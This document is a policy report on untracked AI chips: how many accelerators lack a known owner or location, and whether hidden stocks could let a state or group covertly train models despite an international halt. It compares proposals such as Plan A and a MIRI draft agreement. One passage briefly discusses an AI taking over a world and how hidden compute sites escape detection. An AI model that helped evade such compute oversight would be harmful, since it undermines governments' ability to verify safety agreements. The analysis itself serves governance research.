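# Untracked AI Chips and the Covert Training They Could Supply

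## What it means for an AI chip to be untracked

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known families are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. To train a leading model, a developer runs thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. The usual measure of the job is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers (FLOP). Many proposals for controlling AI start with the chips because they are expensive, specialised and made in few factories.

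A halt is an agreement among governments to stop training AI models above a set scale. None is in force, though the idea has moved closer to mainstream politics. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what a strict halt might contain. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model of its time. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Governments would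 have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared facilities open to inspection.

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser design, a deal between the United States and China under which companies go on developing AI, slowly and in the open. Both designs need somebody to know where the chips are, because covert training, which breaks the agreement and stays hidden from its inspectors, also needs chips.

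New chips are easier to track than existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than twenty, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hundred thousand of them can train the same model whether they make up a tenth of the world's chips or a thousandth. Software updates can't easily bring old chips under control remotely, because an owner whom nobody can find can decline to install them.

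### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate by the research group Epoch AI of which companies hold the world's AI chips, calculates a chip's H100e value by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

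A chip can work on numbers stored in 8 bits or, more precisely but more slowly, in 16 bits. An H100 performs about 2×10^15 operations per second at 8 bits and about 1×10^15 at 16 bits. H100e counts usually refer to the 8-bit rate, while analysts usually calculate training compute at the 16-bit rate, so multiplying a stock of H100e by the wrong rate gives an answer that is off by a factor of two.

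A worked example from Scher and colleagues shows how easily a reader can misjudge a cluster's training time by a factor of two. They take 16 H100s running at 8 bits and at 50% utilisation (the share of peak speed that a real run achieves). The cluster performs 16 × 2×10^15 × 0.5, or about 1.6×10^16, operations a second, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. At 16 bits it would need about fifteen days and four years. The example is consistent with the draft, which counts operations in whichever format gives the higher total. But the draft defines its H100-equivalent by the 16-bit rate, so a reader who used that definition and missed the counting rule would get double the time.

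Both definitions give the same number of H100e for a chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. They give different numbers for chips with no 8-bit mode, because Epoch AI substitutes the 16-bit rate, so a chip that matches an H100 at 16 bits could count as only half of one. The unit also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which limit real workloads. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that includes them when comparing chips for running models. The draft agreement treats memory separately, covering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or total memory.

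### Five things one can know about a chip

Someone may know that a chip was produced, that its maker sold it, who owns it, where it is, and what it is computing. The public knows much less about the later items in this list than the earlier ones.

Sales are the best-covered part, but even there public data "can be fragmented and incomplete", according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI uses company earnings, analysts' research and press reports to estimate a total of more than 15 million H100e. Its ownership estimates rest on similar material and leave a significant minority of the chips under "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. Most of these owners have no reason to hide. Their chips are unattributed, meaning that they are known to have reached a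 buyer but public estimates don't identify which one.

The sites where chips are installed are harder to track. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) draws on a dataset of over 500 large systems, which it estimates covers only 10–20% of those that exist. How the chips are used is barely visible from outside.

Suppose a server contains eight H100s. The fabricator has a record of the chips. Nvidia sells them to a company that assembles servers and books the revenue on delivery, so an analyst can then count them as sold, although no final user has them yet. The assembler sells the server to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to a small cloud company abroad. Public estimates now include the chips under "Other", though the cloud company and its bank know who owns them. The company puts the server in a rented hall that isn't on any list. An inspector eventually finds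 it and writes down the serial numbers, so the owner and site are both on record. That evening, a customer the cloud company has never met rents the server through an intermediary, and nobody can tell the inspector what it is running. A month later the company sells the server, and the records of its owner and site are both out of date.

Inspectors do not always learn the five facts in that order. They might find a rack in a shared building and establish what it is doing before learning whose it is. A halt requires knowing both of the last two facts about nearly every chip. Scher and Thiergart say governments could be confident that no dangerous covert development is under way if they had accounted for nearly all AI chips and could verify that those chips were doing something else.

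An "untracked" chip is one whose owner or location is unknown to whoever has to verify a halt. The term is broader than "diverted", which describes a chip that someone has moved to a place or buyer that export rules forbid. Many sources call diverted chips "smuggled". Both terms differ from "grey market", which refers to the resale of chips outside the maker's authorised channels and may be legal where it happens.

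### No registry, but many partial records

A registry would be an official, up-to-date list of each chip's owner and location. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips then in existence, and nothing published since suggests that this has changed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a registry as a proposal that governments could carry out in the near term. In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen recommend making a single entity responsible for knowing the intended location of each exported chip, even after the chip changes hands, which suggests that no entity has that responsibility now. A government could keep a classified list, and China may have its own count of the chips on its soil, but neither would help an inspector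 from a rival country.

There is no registry of AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. BIS does have less reliable sources, which Feldgoise listed in an interview published by Tavenner (2026) as *Should We Track AI Chips?*: trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' disclosures, and checks on buyers overseas. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The lack of a registry has led some writers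 to overstate how little is known, as Dorsey (2026) does in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* when writing of the most advanced chips, "We have no idea where they go."

Each of these records is partial. A licence names the approved buyer but may not reveal a later resale, and a hidden tracker covers only a shipment that someone already suspected. Most of them exist to catch illegal exports, so they provide little information about chips that never left the United States or Chinese chips sold in China.

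The new rules have the same bias. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed licences since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales there to qualifying US-headquartered users do not need a licence, but the exporter must report them. This will create useful records of new transactions in the five countries, but not of the chips that were already there.

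The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further and require location verification, which checks that a chip is where it should be. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), applies to chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In mid-November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that senators might add this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill. Even if it passes, it would produce warnings about diverted exports but not a list of the world's chips.

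### Untracked by whom

A chip can be hidden from one government and known to another. When a smuggler brings a server into China, BIS loses track of it. But selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so the buyer has much less reason to hide the server there, and the Chinese government could probably find it easily if it wanted to. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had entered China this way by the end of 2025. Whether those chips count as untracked under a halt depends largely on whether Beijing declares them.

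Washington can compel an American company to disclose what is in its data centres, but Chinese officials would have only Washington's word for the answer. Scher and colleagues expect each power to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary declarations as a basis for trust. Their draft agreement requires each party to submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and to renew it at least every 90 days. It also provides for inspections and leaves the United States and China free to gather their own intelligence.

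Rented chips pose the opposite problem, since the hardware is visible but the user is not. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Epoch AI's ownership data don't identify the user either, because they credit rented computing power to the cloud company that supplies it. Until recently, US rules generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. The November rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule pressures cloud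 companies to find out who their customers are, but an inspector would still have to check what those customers run.

### Who might evade a halt

How much this matters depends on who is cheating. A state that has signed the agreement is the most difficult case, because the police, customs officers and tax inspectors who would normally help find hidden chips work for the evader. Scher and Thiergart plan for a government willing to spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project, and perhaps billions more on defeating the inspectors. They aim to make cheating orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. Scher and colleagues concede that moving chips into declared facilities may not give enough assurance if a country tries to undermine the process on its own territory.

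A state outside the agreement does not need to hide anything. Other governments may know where its data centres are but have no right to enter them, so they do not know what the data centres are used for and, if they found out, would lack the means to stop it. The draft tries to prevent such a state from getting chips and chipmaking equipment.

A company acting without its government's help is in a much weaker position, because the authorities can demand reports of every cluster, examine distributors' sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres. Any employee may also become a whistleblower.

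That leaves smaller groups with a few chips each. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to stay outside declared facilities. Three eight-chip servers in one building would break the limit. On the assumptions of the earlier example, those 24 chips would take about sixteen months to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of loose chips, not for a register of every one, because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once inspectors have catalogued the larger clusters. That expectation would be wrong if the catalogue had large gaps.

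## Three views of how much untracked chips matter

Scher and colleagues expect few chips to escape a thorough search. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2040*, is also optimistic, for partly different reasons. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory think a halt is most likely to fail at finding hidden chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, thinks very few of them go missing in the first place.

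### Too few hidden chips to catch up

The AI Futures Project released Plan A, the central scenario of *AI 2040*, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) but can delay it until the world is ready.

The group's argument about hidden chips starts with supply. The few factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them, so the U.S. and Chinese governments can order the factories to sell only to licensed customers. After that, a cheat has to make do with the chips it already holds.

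Existing chips are a little harder to track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says that most of them sit in data centres the size of small cities. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then move them to licensed sites, where the other side's auditors could see what they are running.

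The plan assumes the worst about the remaining 1.5%, that a government has hidden as many chips as it can and is training the most dangerous military AI it can build. Its hypothetical Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100e at a time when the world has around 200 million and devotes half of them to AI research, a ratio of one to 200. The plan treats computing power as a main driver of progress. By the plan's calculation, the project would therefore need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. On this account, the deal's members have about ten years to get what they want from it. Astral Codex Ten considers this less of a risk than the agreement collapsing.

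The estimate depends on keeping good algorithms from the covert project. An evader can copy a published algorithm much more easily than a data centre, so Plan A holds back research on algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through the addition of monitored chips. *Plan A* also expects better tools for catching cheats by 2040, including reliable lie detectors, which one of its authors rates as about two-thirds likely in its scenario. It still says inspectors would very probably discover a project of that size without such tools, but with less confidence. The suggestions for further work on *Plan A* describe the modelling of covert projects as a "current best guess".

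The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop everyone, so they can't rely on a cheat falling behind a moving frontier. They therefore try to restrict both the chips and the research a covert project needs. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient, because it makes every hidden chip more useful. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that work, so governments could watch for violations by interviewing them and gathering intelligence. A member of the institute's team adds that chips wear out, so a hidden stock that nobody can replenish should shrink.

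The draft agreement says "it's hard to predict" how successful its measures would be. The same team member guessed that the search would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e, but said nobody knows. The top of that range matches the size of the covert project in Plan A, and the bottom is one-fiftieth of it. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it.

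This difference between the two groups matters a great deal for a halt. In an online debate with critics, a Plan A co-author wrote that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a country little strategic advantage under Plan A but might matter strategically under Plan S, the shutdown that *AI 2040* sets out as an alternative. The co-author imagined a 2040 in which talks on restarting AI development have stalled and a covert project, its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient than in 2030, is a few years from automating AI research.

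The critic, who favoured destroying much of the chip industry as part of a shutdown, thought there was a more than 70% chance that spies would expose such a project. The critic also expected most of its chips to break within about five years, and argued that a clever AI would find it harder to take over a world with few robots and data centres to seize. Both sides are guessing informally, but their guesses show that the one-to-200 ratio supports a slow, open race much better than it supports a halt.

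### Enough hidden chips to defeat a halt

The pessimists' best argument is about how small a violation inspectors must be able to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under someone's control. They divide this into three jobs: stopping violations at monitored sites, steering all new chips into those sites, and finding the existing chips that owners have hidden. They then examine how each job changes as a violation requires less computing power, and call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

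Monitoring remains effective at the sites it covers. Inspectors check each chip individually, so it matters little whether a violation takes a hundred thousand chips or a hundred. If the checks leave doubt, the authorities can cut the power to the building.

New chips are also manageable because there are few suppliers. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, governments can halt its production. Secret factories might become possible if much simpler chips were enough for a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such factories to remain easier to find than the sites where the chips would run.

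Smaller hidden sites leave less evidence. A site with 10,000 H100e has cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, while 100 H100e fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive outside. A small site also employs fewer people and leaves less paperwork. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100e but would struggle below that. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for and treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

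The next premise is that the required site gets smaller every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes a site of 10,000 H100e when a halt begins. If the trend continued and the training time stayed the same, it would take about 1,100 H100e after two years and about 120 after four. The evader's site would shrink from one that satellites can pick out to one that nearly fits in a container, and the evader would need no new chips.

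Koopmanschap and Barten also point to methods for training across slow connections, which would let an evader spread one job over many sites. The pessimistic view depends on either these methods working or the falling requirement putting dangerous training within reach of a single small site. Otherwise, a million chips scattered among ten thousand small sites would be much less dangerous.

If both jobs involving known chips succeed and the search fails, Koopmanschap and Barten write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show." They still call the control of hardware a promising approach, and they don't conclude that a halt is hopeless. They point out that if the supply of new chips is under control, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts.

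The paper's figure of 10,000 H100e comes from a single piece of open research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, which would favour the optimists. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out gaming GPUs and ordinary processors and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and these omissions favour the pessimists. Their figure of a million is also uncertain. They start with 4.5 million chips that public data do not match to a named company and judge that further work could trace many of them, but they do not do that work.

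Critics of Plan A give a different reason to expect the requirement to fall. One argued in the online debate that rules for giant data centres do little good if researchers can keep publishing, because somebody may eventually publish an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. Plan A looks vulnerable to this because it requires AI companies to publish their research, and a covert project could read all of it.

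The proposal's answer is that publication reduces the incentive to do such research, since a company that pays for a discovery has to share it with competitors. The proposal would also have regulators hold back dangerous lines of work. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, has reportedly conceded that the regulators would have to do most of the slowing. Scher and colleagues propose banning the research outright, which avoids this problem but would require inspectors to detect work that needs very little equipment. Early research cited by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team found that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations had been possible with less computing power than 16 H100s provide.

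Plan A's supporters call the deal "trustless", meaning that it works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. Inspectors can calculate a share such as the 98.5% only if they know the total number of chips, and any chips that a government kept out of the records would be missing from both the number found and the total. Sellers' records give a good total for chips that Nvidia sells to private companies. They would be a weaker check on chips that a Chinese factory delivered to a Chinese state agency, because the same government would have power over both the seller and the buyer.

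Both camps agree that a deal would eventually stop working. Astral Codex Ten accepts that a trustless deal becomes impossible once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The blog's author hopes to be done with the deal by then and expects that to be feasible within a decade or two. Koopmanschap and Barten give no date.

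### Nvidia's case that little goes missing

Nvidia has given its view in brief responses to news reports, so its reasoning has to be partly inferred. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava said in October 2026 that it had found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through systems linked to the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and US rules bar its sale to China. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

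The strongest argument for that position starts with who buys the chips. Sellers may supply them only to approved buyers who agree not to pass them on to barred parties. Many buyers are very large companies whose purchases are hard to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to their owners. Nvidia also has sales records that the public cannot see.

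Nvidia can stop supplying customers that look suspicious. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. On this view, the chips that still get through come in batches too small to train a leading model, like the 32 in China, which would fill four ordinary eight-chip servers.

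Nvidia's statements are about export controls, not a halt. But if the company is right, inspectors could begin a halt with a nearly complete list of its chips and their first buyers, and would spend most of their time confirming where the chips are.

Even the estimates that Nvidia disputes give some support to its claim that smuggling is small beside its sales. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, less than 5% of the world's stock. But Epoch AI also estimates that these chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and they exceed the 500,000 H100e that the AI Futures Project gives its covert project. Nvidia can therefore be right while the smuggled chips are still numerous enough to equip the kind of programme that a halt is meant to prevent.

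The recent cases also leave the argument weaker than Nvidia makes it sound. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the ban. A customer cut off by one seller may still be able to buy from others. Lava's count of 32 chips is a minimum, since the firm could count only the chips it could see. According to Tom's Hardware, it could not work out where they physically were.

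There are other reasons to be cautious about Nvidia's claim. The company has a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls, and its sales records don't cover chips made by Chinese competitors. But it has the best data on its own sales, so outsiders shouldn't ignore what it says, even though they can't check the claim until the company publishes more of what it knows.

### The questions that divide them

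A simple calculation connects the disagreements. Let U be the number of chips that are unaccounted for when a halt begins, and f the fraction of those that inspectors go on to find. If each remaining chip performs r operations a year in a real training run, then a covert project that lasts T years can perform at most

U × (1 − f) × r × T

operations. The project succeeds if this total reaches C, the number of operations that a dangerous model requires. The formula flatters the evader by assuming that every hidden chip works on one job and never breaks. It also treats C as fixed, although much of the argument is about how fast C would fall.

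Nvidia says very few chips are unaccounted for at the start, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate about a million. They differ partly because they define "accounted for" differently, since a chip that Nvidia sold to an approved buyer can still be untracked from an inspector's point of view. Agreeing on U would require a common definition and a count that includes chips from every maker.

The AI Futures Project relies heavily on paperwork to find those chips. A sales record works as well for a small site as for a large one, provided it leads inspectors to the building. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that records can identify most owners but doubt that they will always lead to the building, and the physical search they would fall back on works badly for small sites. The fraction f would also be lower if the evader were a government, which can alter or withhold the records that inspectors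 rely on.

Whether the remaining chips could supply enough training to matter depends on C as well as on the number of chips, and the camps disagree about both. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which forbid training above a limit. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a covert training run just within the highest limit could exceed the lowest almost a thousandfold. The answer also depends on whether scattered chips can train a model together and, for Plan A, on how far the open projects would have advanced by the time the covert one finished.

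A longer halt could help or hurt the evader. The project would have more years to compute, and researchers would have more years to reduce C, but more chips would fail and the project's staff would have more time to reveal it. The AI Futures Project thinks the evader would need more than a decade and wants the deal to have achieved its purpose by then. Scher and colleagues are prepared for a halt that lasts decades, which would require the ban on research to slow the threefold annual fall in C. Nobody knows how much such a ban would slow it, because no government has tried one.

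## How many chips have no known owner

Analysts cannot directly count chips with no known owner, so they estimate how many AI chips exist and subtract those whose owners they can name. The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, roughly half of them that year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 an older total of more than 15 million, which used Nvidia accounts that ended in October 2025.

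### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia does not publish how many chips it ships each quarter, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's reported revenue from AI chips and servers, which came to just over $263 billion between February 2022 and October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among Nvidia's chip models, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia executives have told investors. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

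In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, the generation that followed the H100. Epoch's price range for the B200, the main Blackwell chip then on sale, is $33,000 to $42,000, so that revenue would have bought 260,000 to 330,000 chips. At roughly 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 650,000 to 830,000 H100e.

The main weakness of this method is uncertainty about prices. Published figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include part of the cost of the surrounding server. For *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges and publishes the median with a 90% interval. The top of most intervals is about twice the bottom.

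Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one good check on Epoch's model when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but Epoch's includes fewer Blackwells, and each Blackwell provides far more H100e than a Hopper. If Huang's figures were exact and every Blackwell missing from Epoch's count were a full-strength model, Epoch would have undercounted by about 0.85 million H100e. The true gap is probably smaller, since Epoch may have overlooked sales of cheaper, slower Blackwells.

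Google doesn't sell its TPUs on the open market, so Epoch starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, then works out a price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the TPUv7, this gives about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, in which case the same money would have bought 50% more chips.

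Amazon's chips have been the hardest to count. In January 2026, Epoch used satellite images, company statements and analysts' work to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon announced a figure of 1.4 million. The difference is roughly 0.7 million H100e.

Epoch also tracks AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. It leaves out Intel, several start-ups, and the in-house chips of Meta and Microsoft, which it thinks together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent would be 2 million H100e. Its count also excludes unsold stock, and Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025.

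### Assigning chips to owners

Google built TPUs and Amazon built Trainium chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI counts all of those chips up to the end of 2025 as theirs. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server manufacturers.

Epoch begins with the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. To divide that half, Epoch averages estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, and attributes 21% of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

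Few new estimates were available for 2025, so Epoch adjusted the old ones to fit everything else it knew, which it calls "an exercise in reconciliation". For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%, because Meta's capital spending had grown so fast that a steady 11% would have meant a shrinking portion of that spending went to Nvidia. Small adjustments like this change the chip counts substantially. Epoch's estimate for Oracle, between 7% and 8%, comes to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, so each percentage point represents nearly 70,000 H100e, and Meta's two extra points about 140,000.

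Two other companies have published enough for Epoch to skip this step. Epoch estimates that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, holds about 550,000 H100e, based on the capacity of its two large data centres near Memphis. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, told investors that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and has reported its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of only 811,000 to 866,000. A fleet of that size should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

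The table sets out the resulting accounts. The hyperscalers' row applies their 71% share, as Epoch AI estimates it, to the total.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | about 14.3 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |

### The 4.5 million left over

The table's first three rows add up to the 15.7 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten match to named companies. The other two rows, 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with other owners, make up the remaining 4.5 million or so. They judge that "on the order of a million" chips are really unaccounted for, but this estimate isn't based on a list of names.

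They also write "chips" where Epoch counts H100e. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100e are only about 520,000 physical GPUs. The difference matters to anyone searching for the chips, because a million H100e could be a million H100s in 125,000 eight-chip servers, or 400,000 Blackwells in about 5,600 large racks that hold 72 each.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 15.7 million chips as traced to their owners, which is too strong. For Microsoft, Epoch estimated the company's share of Nvidia's revenue and converted that into chips. Nobody has followed the individual chips. Nvidia's own figures are also partly estimates, because it sells to many customers through intermediaries. In its annual report, it describes the revenue it attributes to them as "an estimation based upon multiple factors". About a fifth of its revenue in the latest financial year came from customers based in Taiwan, many of them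 presumably server manufacturers. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from those customers was for end users in the United States and Europe.

Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei chips and for Nvidia chips sold legally in China add up to about 1.11 million H100e, nearly all of the 1.12 million. That leaves too little room for diverted chips, whose median estimate is 660,000 H100e. Nvidia sold those chips too, and Epoch AI assumes that none of them passed through the largest named buyers, so they are almost certainly among the 3.36 million H100e that belong to "everyone else".

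### Who the other owners are

Some chips in that row have known owners. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025, but Epoch's charts put Tesla under "Other" to keep the display simple. Epoch also puts AMD's MI300A chips there, including the 44,500 in El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory.

The largest group is probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. After CoreWeave, the best known include Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe, and Epoch AI says there are at least dozens more. Many of their customers are AI companies that need to know whose machines they are renting, and their lenders and landlords also know who they are. A government could probably identify most of the neoclouds in its own country within weeks, but it would then have to check which chips each one held.

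Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote and companies usually own. These brought in about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. That would be around a million H100e in nine months at the rate implied by Oracle's purchases. Many of the owners are neoclouds, so adding the two groups would count some chips twice.

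Public information allows a rough attempt at the tracing that Koopmanschap and Barten don't do. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next fifteen neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those fifteen should have less than 0.85 million H100e between them. Subtracting that, Tesla's 0.12 million and the 0.66 million diverted chips from 3.36 million leaves about 1.7 million. This figure is unreliable because the comparison may measure revenue or power rather than chips, and the number of diverted chips is uncertain. But it suggests that "on the order of a million" is a reasonable, perhaps slightly low, estimate of the chips whose owners an outsider can't name.

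The 1.7 million figure is not a good estimate of hidden chips, since a halt that required declarations would give most of these buyers a reason to list what they own. Nobody can tell from outside whether 1% or 30% of those chips would go undeclared.

### A million chips that did not exist

Epoch launched its ownership data on 6 April 2026 and corrected it nine days later. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", so they were counted twice. This inflated "Other", and with it the world total, by around 1 million H100e, or about 5% (Epoch AI, 2026).

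In that first week, the subtraction would have overstated the number of chips without a known owner by a million. Koopmanschap and Barten consulted the page they cite on 20 May, so their total probably comes from the corrected data. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the error, but the error was as large as the stock that Koopmanschap and Barten are trying to estimate, and careful people made it in ordinary bookkeeping.

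If Epoch has miscounted TPUs, the remainder does not change, because the world total and Google's holding are wrong by the same amount. For the same reason, the Trainium mistake did not affect the remainder. But an error in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips would change it. Subtracting the other makers' chips from the world total leaves roughly 13 or 14 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and Epoch thinks the five hyperscalers hold about 60% of them. If they really held 55%, the row for everyone else would grow by nearly 0.7 million H100e.

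Better public data would reduce these errors, but only the companies' own records could remove most of them. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, and Microsoft knows how many it has received. An inspector who could compare the two sets of records would not need to estimate a price or a market share. Until an inspector can do this, nobody can use the remainder calculated from public data to show whether a covert stock exists.

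### Owners without addresses

Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell us where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for 15% of the 20.2 million H100e, or about 3 million. Epoch's researchers looked for candidate sites in public sources and confirmed the details from permits, company documents and satellite images. If named companies own all of those sites, another 12.7 million H100e have a named owner but aren't in the catalogue.

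By September 2025, for example, Oracle's data centre in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, held about 250,000 H100e, around half of what Epoch AI thinks Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first three quarters of the year. The rest went to other Oracle buildings or was waiting for installation, and Oracle presumably knows where those chips are.

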